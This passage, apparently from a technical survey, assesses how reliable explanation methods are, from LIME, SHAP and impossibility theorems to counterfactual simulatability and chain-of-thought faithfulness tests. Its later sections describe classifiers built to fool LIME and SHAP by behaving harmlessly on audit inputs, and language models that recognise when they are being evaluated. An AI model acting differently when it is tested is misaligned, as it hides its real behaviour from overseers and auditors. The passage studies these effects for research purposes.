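where $\ell$ is the error of surrogate $g$ at input $x$. So $d$ is the largest error that even the best surrogate makes somewhere. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another on which its largest error is at least $d$. For the cube between −2 and 2, the best line has a slope of 3 and still misses by 2 in places. Every other line must miss by at least 2 somewhere in that range, and the tangent misses by 8 at $x=2$.

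The theorem assumes only that the error is zero exactly when the surrogate and the model agree. It is trivial if the model belongs to the surrogate class, because $d$ is then 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere. It also doesn't specify where the bad neighbourhood lies, so an explanation could still work well close to the input, which is all that Ribeiro and colleagues asked of LIME.

In Han and colleagues' experiment with a neural network that predicts life expectancy, the test used largely determined which explanation methods did best. The experimenters altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should leave the output almost unchanged if the ranking is good. LIME and Kernel SHAP were among the best methods when the experimenters set those features to zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did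 best when they added random noise instead.

### What attributions can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger result about the area right around the input. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

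Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone. One applicant scores 0.5, and the baseline applicants average 0.3, so completeness gives income an attribution of +0.2. This attribution depends only on the applicant's present score and the average, so it can't be used to predict whether a higher income would help this applicant. The model's output could rise, fall or stay flat as this applicant's income increases, as long as the scores of people with very different incomes keep the average at 0.3.

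Bilodeau and colleagues turned this into a theorem about any rule for inferring local behaviour from the attribution, for example whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. They proved that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

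A coin toss scores exactly 1, so the rule can't be guaranteed to beat guessing. Both rates are for the model on which the rule does worst, so the theorem doesn't imply that attributions are misleading for most models.

It assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

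If the whole baseline lies inside the neighbourhood, the proof fails because distant inputs can't shift the average. If the model is known to be linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly, but they can fail on other simple models. For functions of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues found a setting in which the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

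It also helps to give up completeness, as the gradient does. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. Instead of using attributions, the user can query the model directly. In one example with ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect sensitivity over 90% of the time with no false alarms.

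To test whether trained networks behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on images.

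Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user must already know about a model to learn anything from an explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction left possible. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative once the user knows a limit on the model's complexity, such as a maximum curvature or tree depth.

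For the cube, a slope of 0 at $x=0$ does not by itself constrain $f(0.1)$. If the reader also knows that the second derivative stays between −6 and 6 for inputs from −1 to 1, then $f(0.1)$ must lie within $6\times0.1^2/2=0.03$ of $f(0)=0$. At $x=1$, the same limit allows $f(1)$ to be anything from −3 to 3.

### Predicting answers from a written explanation

These theorems are about explanations such as scores and gradients, while a sentence can state a rule and the cases it covers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability: whether an explanation lets people correctly infer the model's outputs on other inputs. Their test had four steps:

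1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a question and explained its answer, either before answering (a chain of thought) or afterwards.
2. Language models wrote related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. A judge decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Questions with no implied answer dropped out.
4. The model answered the remaining questions. Precision is the share of its answers that matched the implied ones.

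In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there.

| Precision | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no factual questions (human judges) | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
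| Choosing the reply people prefer (GPT-4 as judge) | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen, Zhong and colleagues expected chains of thought to do better, but found no clear difference. Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility (correlation 0.012), so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models' behaviour easier to predict.

Precision has two weaknesses. Judges filled gaps in an explanation with their own general knowledge, so a model that followed its stated rule could still fail because it had a fact wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a judge could often have guessed the model's answer without any explanation.

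Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, corrected for such guesses. They had five language models predict another model's answers with and without its explanation, and measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of a possible 30 points, so the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 30%.

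Mayne and colleagues compare their set of related questions to the region on which LIME fits its surrogate. If a question changes only one detail, it can't test whether the explanation captures interactions between details. If it changes too much, the answer depends on things the explanation doesn't cover. For example, an explanation that a hummingbird outweighs a pea won't help predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. They therefore used real records from seven datasets, such as descriptions of heart patients and job histories, and paired each record with others that differed in at most two features.

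Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. Average NSG varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve into the men when the experimenters swapped the sexes.

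Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with both people and language models making the predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same before-and-after design to feature attributions put into words and to models' own rationales. It is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of explanation.

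The benefit may not extend to less orderly tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using predictors that ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. The explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these claims were often wrong. They misled strong predictors, which presumably would have guessed better on their own.

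It is unclear what counts as a correct prediction for longer outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit et al., 2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that its news summaries include the key event. A reader can't use this to predict the exact wording of the next summary, but can predict that a summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony.

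### LAMP fits a surrogate to the model's stated reasons

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, combine the two kinds of explanation. LIME and AttriCoT delete parts of a text, but LAMP (Local Attribution Mapping Probe) changes the importance that a model assigns to its own reasons:

1. **Collect reasons.** The model classifies a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. It reports a probability and a list of factors with importance weights. After ten rounds, the model condenses the 50 factors into five.
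2. **Perturb.** LAMP changes the five weights by small random amounts.
3. **Query.** The model sees the text again with the altered weights and reports a new probability. LAMP does this 50 times.
4. **Fit** a linear model that predicts the probability from the weights.

The size of the random changes sets the neighbourhood. If they are too large, the true relationship curves away from the line, and if they are too small, there are too few useful data points to average out the noise in the model's answers. Chen, Ko and colleagues approximate the expected squared error for changes of up to $\delta$ as

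$$\text{MSE}(\delta)=\frac{\|H\|_F^2\,\delta^4}{36}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^d},\qquad \delta^*=\left(\frac{9d\,\sigma^2}{n\,\|H\|_F^2}\right)^{\frac{1}{4+d}}$$

$H$ measures curvature, $\sigma^2$ is here the noise variance, $n$ is the number of queries and $d$ is the number of factors. The first term grows with $\delta$ and the second shrinks, and $\delta^*$ minimises their sum. LAMP estimates the curvature from its own data and discards changes larger than $\delta^*$. This raised R-squared by 0.01 to 0.16.

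The formula is a rough guide because its noise term comes from the simpler problem of fitting a constant, and its curvature term covers only second-order curvature. For the cube at $x=0$, that curvature is 0, so the formula would allow an unlimited radius, even though the surrogate's slope there depends entirely on the radius.

| R-squared | Film reviews | Harmless or controversial prompts | Hateful text |
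|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The surrogates therefore left between 58% and 84% of the variation unexplained, and some of that is random variation between runs. Chen, Ko and colleagues reply that a confident model's probability barely changes, which leaves little variation to explain. R-squared was higher when the model was unsure, but still only 0.22 to 0.59. They also report that 466 of 529 surrogates showed no sign of non-linearity in a statistical test, but with about 50 noisy answers per surrogate, such a test could easily miss non-linearity.

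A model might respond to altered weights only because the prompt mentions them. To check, the researchers had a language model rewrite each text to emphasise some factors more and others less. The original model then reported a probability and weights for the new text, and the researchers used the surrogate to predict the probability from the weights. The average squared error was between 0.004 and 0.076, usually well below that of LIME and SHAP surrogates built on individual words. But the researchers didn't compare this with the error from predicting that the probability would stay the same, which might also have been low because the rewrites kept most of the original meaning.

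Chen, Ko and colleagues describe the surrogate as a summary of how reported probabilities respond to reported weights. They advise against using it to explain the underlying mechanism, and they don't claim to measure faithfulness.

### Is a correct prediction evidence of the mechanism?

An explanation can predict a model well even if it comes from a different model. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on cheap models to explain expensive ones such as GPT-4o. These explanations had over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made by querying the expensive model itself. That figure is partly due to selection, because Liu and colleagues kept only cheap models that passed a 90% threshold on a sample, and only inputs on which both models gave the same answer. Even so, a surrogate fitted without querying GPT-4o on perturbed inputs can't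 owe its success to anything specific to GPT-4o's internal workings.

Mayne and colleagues found much the same with prose explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Across the five families, the replacements kept between 88% and 95% of the original benefit. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Most of the predictive value therefore came from something another model could supply, such as a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer.

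The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points are better evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider shown the same answer could not match them. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to how they decide. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) recommends a similar comparison for language models' explanations of human choices. It argues that predicting a choice accurately isn't enough to explain it, and that an explanation must also beat rivals that could predict or narrate the choice without tracking its cause. A small advantage over outsiders still doesn't show that the explanation describes the computation, since a model could have information about its own habits without having information about what produces them.

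Failed predictions are more informative than successful ones. GPT-5.2's principle of inaction can't have been the whole reason for its choice, because the principle implies the same choice when the sexes are swapped, and the model's choice changed. A failed prediction is weaker evidence against an explanation if the model's answers vary from run to run, or if the prediction relied on a fact that the explanation didn't mention.

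Successful predictions are better evidence when the neighbourhood is widened to include inputs on which rival mechanisms would give different answers. If a model still answers correctly when the numbers in the cafeteria problem are changed at random, it is probably not just recalling a familiar puzzle. But such testing cannot distinguish between two methods of addition that both always give the right sum.

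## Do repeated runs and different tests agree?

Two explanations of one prediction can differ because the method drew different random samples, because the input changed slightly, or because someone used a different method. More computing time reduces sampling noise but doesn't determine which method to use. Reasoning traces vary too, although different traces don't necessarily contradict each other.

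### Running LIME twice

Each run of LIME fits its surrogate to a new random set of altered copies of the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cites Lee and colleagues, who saw LIME colour the patches of an image differently from one run to the next.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that this noise fades as the number of altered copies, $n$, grows, provided the model is linear. LIME's coefficients approach fixed values, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They ran LIME 20 times on the model $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$, with eight other features that had no effect. With 10,000 copies per run, the coefficients clustered around 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and 0 for the rest.

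They then reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, and the second feature's coefficient fell to 0. For numerical features, LIME compares copies in the same quartile as the original with copies in other quartiles. At this width, the weighted average of the second feature was the same in both groups, so LIME found no difference. Repeated runs would have agreed on this wrong answer. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), by the same two researchers, shows that LIME can also mislead even with unlimited samples when a model divides its inputs into boxes, as decision trees do.

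A theorem in *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of copies that is always enough for LIME's explanation to stabilize. That number contains the factor $2^{4d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so each added feature multiplies it by at least 16. In practice, far fewer copies can be enough. Krishna, Han and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that 500 were enough for news texts averaging about 44 words.

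Users can also ask for an error bar. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each feature a range of likely values as well as a score. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the ranges overlapped after 100 altered copies, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000 copies, the defendant's sex clearly ranked first. To reach a range of width $W$ after an initial $S$ copies, the user needs about

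$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/c)^2}-S$$

more. Here $s^2$ is the surrogate's weighted squared error, $\bar\pi$ is the average closeness weight and $c$ is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. Halving the width takes four times as many copies in total. If 500 copies give a width of 0.2, a width of 0.1 will take about 1,500 more.

Slack and colleagues checked the 95% ranges from 100 copies against the scores that the same method gave with 10,000 copies. Across 13 datasets, BayesLIME's ranges contained those scores 91% to 97% of the time, and BayesSHAP's 88% to 98%. Because the comparison was with the same method's scores, the ranges measure sampling error, not faithfulness. For the hall light with two switches, an equal-weight BayesLIME would give ranges that narrow around 0 as copies are added, although both switches matter. BayesLIME also estimates the mismatch between surrogate and model, and this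 estimate would stay large here, so the user could see that the surrogate fits poorly.

### Changing the input slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much an explanation can change when the input barely does:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by scoring the input's features. Their explanations of a linear classifier were stable, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. Adding a little noise to handwritten digits hardly affected the network's confidence but sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically. Gradient maps had the same problem. Two almost identical photographs of a bull mastiff got probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 but very different maps.

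Some of LIME's apparent sensitivity may be sampling noise, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't mention using the same random perturbations for both inputs they compare. If two explanations differ by 0.01 through chance alone, and their inputs are 0.0001 apart, the ratio of those differences is 100.

How stable an explanation should be is also debatable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see its reliance on background noise, even if that reliance changes from input to input. Someone who wants to learn about the subject the model predicts needs an explanation steadier than the model. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved stability guarantees for SHAP and other methods, and these guarantees depend on how smooth the model is.

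A wider neighbourhood also helps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for a continuous version of LIME, the ratio above can't exceed the model's steepest gradient divided by $2\sigma$. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this limit but makes the explanation less local.

An explanation method can easily be stable without being accurate, since one that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found that LIME was the least stable of three methods but also the most accurate when tested on models whose workings the experimenters knew.

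### Different methods, same prediction

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the scores themselves, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Suppose two methods explain why a model rates a defendant as high-risk:

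| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior crimes (+) | Prior crimes (+) |
| 2 | Age (−) | Age (+) |
| 3 | Sex (+) | Type of charge (+) |
| 4 | Type of charge (+) | Time in jail (−) |

Three of the four features are on both lists, so *feature agreement* is 3/4. Prior crimes and age also have the same rank on both, so *rank agreement* is 1/2. Prior crimes and type of charge have the same sign, so *sign agreement* is 1/2. Only prior crimes has both the same rank and the same sign, so *signed rank agreement* is 1/4. Two other measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the user chooses.

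Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five, but the data has only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. On news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well about image patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad hardly agreed about pixels (0.001). Sampling noise can't explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the scores to settle. Han and colleagues showed that differences in neighbourhood are one cause.

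In a second study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7% of those involving that method. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, a criterion that favors plausible explanations. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring a property such as fidelity.

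### Two traces for one question

Two LIME runs on the same prediction both estimate the surrogate that LIME would reach with unlimited samples, so any difference between them is error. Two sampled traces, however, come from separate runs of the model. In the cafeteria problem, one trace might subtract 20 from 23 and then add 6, while another might add 6 first and then subtract 20. Each trace could accurately describe its own run, and an average of the two would describe neither run.

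A claim about a trace should specify whether it concerns one run or the model's usual behaviour. Wei and colleagues designed AttriCoT to find which steps mattered in a single trace, whereas resampling measures effects over the many traces the model could have written.

Variation can still be a warning. If a model rejects a job candidate ten times and gives ten unrelated reasons, something it hasn't stated may be deciding the matter. (The candidate may also simply have ten weaknesses.)

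Variation between traces makes test scores less reliable too. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran several faithfulness tests three times on the same 100 examples. The scores varied widely because the models wrote new explanations each time. Even a single run on 100 examples is imprecise, since if half the traces pass, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

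### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the existing tests measure a model's self-consistency, not its faithfulness. The tests change a question or an explanation and compare the model's outputs before and after, without examining how the model produced them. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model might use different parameters for its answers and its explanations and still keep the two consistent.

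They also ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models. The table shows the share of traces that passed five of these tests on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | A trace passes if | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasing hint | the answer stays the same or the trace mentions the hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Truncation | the answer changes | 53% | 27% | 0% |
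| Filler | the answer changes | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Added mistake | the answer changes | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | the answer stays the same | 47% | 71% | 100% |

GPT-2's answers hardly changed under any of these edits, so it got the maximum score on tests that count an unchanged answer as faithful and zero on tests that count it as unfaithful. Which LLaMA model scores higher also depends on the test. All three models performed close to chance on this task, so there may have been little reasoning for their traces to reflect.

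The criticism that tests measure only consistency applies to some more than others. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a model's decision can match its written intermediate result because a shortcut from the question leads to the same decision. Its stricter measure also changes the intermediate result and requires the decision to change accordingly. Passing that test is evidence that the decision depends on the text, not just that the two agree.

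### How CC-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't require editing the questions. It uses SHAP to check whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input.

1. Estimate the Shapley value $\phi_j$ of each input token for the answer, and divide by the sum of the absolute values, so that answers and explanations are on the same scale.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
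3. Compare the two lists of contributions, $C(P)$ for the answer and $C(E)$ for the explanation, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{C(P)\cdot C(E)}{\|C(P)\|\,\|C(E)\|}$$

A CC-SHAP score of 1 means the inputs contribute to the answer and the explanation in the same pattern, and −1 means the patterns are opposite. If the question, the options and a professor's opinion contribute 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to the answer, but 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation, the score is about 0.56. The individual contributions also show that the score is low because the opinion influenced the answer far more than the explanation.

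In repeated runs, CC-SHAP varied much less than the other tests. But it takes about four minutes per example, and it has SHAP's weaknesses, including the need to run the model on text with words masked out. It also can't detect a false account of how the model used the right inputs. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely said it had carried the one in 36 + 59, both numbers presumably mattered to the sum and to the explanation, so the score could have been high. Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency that is only one step closer to faithfulness.

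*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies concepts that are active inside the model both when it answers directly and when it reasons. It then removes them from the computation that produces the direct answer and measures how far the answer's probability falls.

### Testing the tests

Researchers can check whether a test recognises faithful explanations only if they already know which explanations are faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such explanations by changing one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

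The score, called diagnosticity, is the share of such pairs in which a test rates the faithful explanation higher. Guessing would give 0.5. Across four tasks and two models, none of the seven tests beat 0.5 every time. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly better than chance in five of eight cases. Replacing the trace with filler scored 0.82 on fact-checking with Qwen 2.5 7B, but 0.28 with Gemma 2 9B. On questions that combined several facts, no test did significantly better than chance.

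The 0.5 baseline is unfair for tests that return only a pass or a fail, because two explanations that both pass are tied, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. This helps explain why truncation scored 0.03 as a yes-or-no test and 0.75 when it measured the change in probability. The method also depends on the edits working. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava supplied the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. On the analogies task, the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation in fewer than half the pairs.

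*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) instead compares tests with human labels. The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), for which two experts marked traces as faithful or unfaithful and noted which steps made a trace unfaithful. The table gives the probability that each method rates a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one.

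| Method | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting steps one at a time | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Language model as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Knowing only whether the answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |

The judge's figures cover traces from four models, and the other figures cover traces from two. The experts labelled 45% of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers. A test can therefore appear to detect unfaithfulness when it is detecting wrong answers.

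The test that deletes steps did worse than chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can reconstruct a missing step, whereas a rationalisation written around the answer fails without it. This explanation fits the earlier finding that redundant steps look unimportant when deleted one at a time.

The human labels are open to doubt. Parcalabescu and Frank, like Jacovi and Goldberg, hold that people can't judge faithfulness. The experts looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, and a language model may agree with them only because it relies on the same signs. But the poor result for deletion doesn't depend only on these labels. Angdembay and colleagues found the same result on traces with hints, where the labels came from changed answers. They also cite similar results from Gur-Arieh et al., who, according to *Enhancing Understanding of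 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), built tasks in which the output can show which intermediate computations took place.

### What does a faithfulness percentage mean?

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. A search for set phrases classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. Adding language-model judges raised this to 82.6%, while a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet, gave 69.7%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the gap between classifiers was 30.6 percentage points. *Lie to Me* reports that agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 for hints that appealed to the user's opinion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

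Such a percentage is the share of traces that passed one test, for a particular model, set of questions and judge. To turn it into the share of traces that are faithful, $F$, one would also have to know how often the test passes faithful traces ($a$) and unfaithful ones ($b$):

$$\text{pass rate}=aF+b(1-F)$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.5$, a model whose traces are 80% faithful gets a pass rate of 82%, and one whose traces are 40% faithful gets 66%. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the pass rate does not depend on $F$. For deletion on the human-labelled traces, $a$ would be lower than $b$ at a typical threshold, so more faithful models would get lower pass rates.

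A developer can use the same test to compare two versions of a model without knowing $a$ and $b$, but only if $a$ and $b$ are the same for both versions. If the new version were better at recovering from a deleted step, $a$ would be lower and its score would fall, even if its traces were just as faithful.

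## What if the model behaves differently on test inputs?

LIME and SHAP explain a model using its outputs on altered inputs, many of which could never occur in practice. If LIME changes a defendant's features independently, it may produce a record of a 19-year-old who has spent 25 years in prison. The model's output for that record still affects the explanation. Unfamiliar inputs therefore distort the explanation itself, rather than its score as in the deletion tests, and the explanation may describe behaviour that never occurs in use.

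Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, studied classifiers that judged real defendants in the COMPAS data purely by race but behaved harmlessly on synthetic records. Race should have ranked first in every explanation, but it lost first place in 100% of LIME explanations and 84% of SHAP explanations (67% in a second version of the experiment). For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0. On real records, the classifiers still followed the race-only rule 100% of the time in the LIME experiment and 91% in the SHAP experiment.

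A good fit would not have revealed the problem, because a surrogate can accurately describe the model's behaviour on synthetic records even if it behaves differently on real ones. Changing LIME's kernel width, even by a factor of six, did not help either. A model that wasn't designed to deceive can also cause a milder version of the problem, because its training data did little to determine its output on impossible records.

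### Checking whether test inputs look real

When the synthetic records were hard to tell from real ones, both methods named race again. A model can treat two sets of inputs differently only to the extent that they differ. Suppose a judge sees one input at a time from an equal mix of test inputs and real ones, and the best possible judge identifies the source with accuracy $a$. Then for any behaviour $B$,

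$$\bigl|P(B\mid\text{test})-P(B\mid\text{real})\bigr|\le 2a-1$$

If the best possible judge can only guess ($a=0.5$), the model must behave the same way on both sets. If $a=0.55$, the rates can differ by up to 10 percentage points. An actual judge's accuracy is only a lower bound on $a$, because a better judge might notice something it missed. An auditor can therefore show that test inputs are unrealistic, but can't prove that they are realistic.

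Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look at the model's outputs as well. The auditor collects real records, runs the model on them, and then compares its output for each new record with its outputs for the most similar real ones:

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours that got the same output, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours that got a different one. If a synthetic defendant rated low-risk is at distance 3 from its low-risk neighbours and 1 from its high-risk neighbours, $s$ is 1/4, which is suspiciously low. If synthetic records score much lower than real ones overall, the model probably follows a different rule on the synthetic records.

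On three datasets, this check caught every manipulated classifier without a false alarm when the threshold was right. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, it had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's perturbations are so unrealistic that even unmanipulated classifiers looked odd on them. An auditor with a new dataset would be unlikely to choose such a precise threshold in advance.

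### Repairing the explanation

Carmichael and Scheirer also use the score as a filter, discarding suspicious synthetic records and drawing new ones until there are enough. They measured how well LIME's ranking of features correlated with the features the COMPAS classifier used. The correlation was 0.31 for an unmanipulated classifier and 0.23 or 0.10 for the manipulated ones, which filtering raised to 0.30 or 0.31. The filter needs real records that represent normal use, and it could also discard records that reflect genuine behaviour, such as a sharp age limit that separates two very similar people.

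Other fixes generate more realistic perturbations from the start. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three. Neighborhood SHAP replaces missing features with values from similar records, and EMaP is designed to preserve the overall shape of the data. CLIME uses constraints that an expert writes by hand, and works only on discrete data. All three reduced the effect that Slack and colleagues found, but Carmichael and Scheirer say it is unclear whether Neighborhood SHAP keeps the properties that make SHAP values attractive. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes other methods, which fill in missing features with a trained data generator or with statistical stand-ins called knockoffs.

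Using only realistic test inputs can make it harder to tell which features the model uses. Suppose everyone who comes to the vault has either both keys or neither. Realistic copies of the input would then include only (0,0) and (1,1), and a vault that needs both keys would look the same as one that needs only the first. Likewise, if race and criminal history are closely correlated, realistic records seldom differ in only one of them, so the auditor will struggle to tell which one the model uses.

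In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME and SHAP scores. In their replication of the COMPAS experiment, LIME failed abruptly as the synthetic records became easier to recognise, while SHAP started to fail earlier but more gradually. The product started to fail at about the same point as LIME, then declined gradually. But they did not test it against a classifier designed to mislead the combined method, or check how well it explains ordinary models. Multiplying also loses information, because two negative scores give a positive product, and if the LIME score for race is 0, the product is 0 whatever the SHAP score.

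### Do language models recognise tests?

A question with a planted hint is also an unusual input, and so is a trace with a sentence the model didn't write. Unlike a COMPAS classifier, a language model can reason about why the input is odd and conclude that someone is testing it.

Fortune (2025) reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

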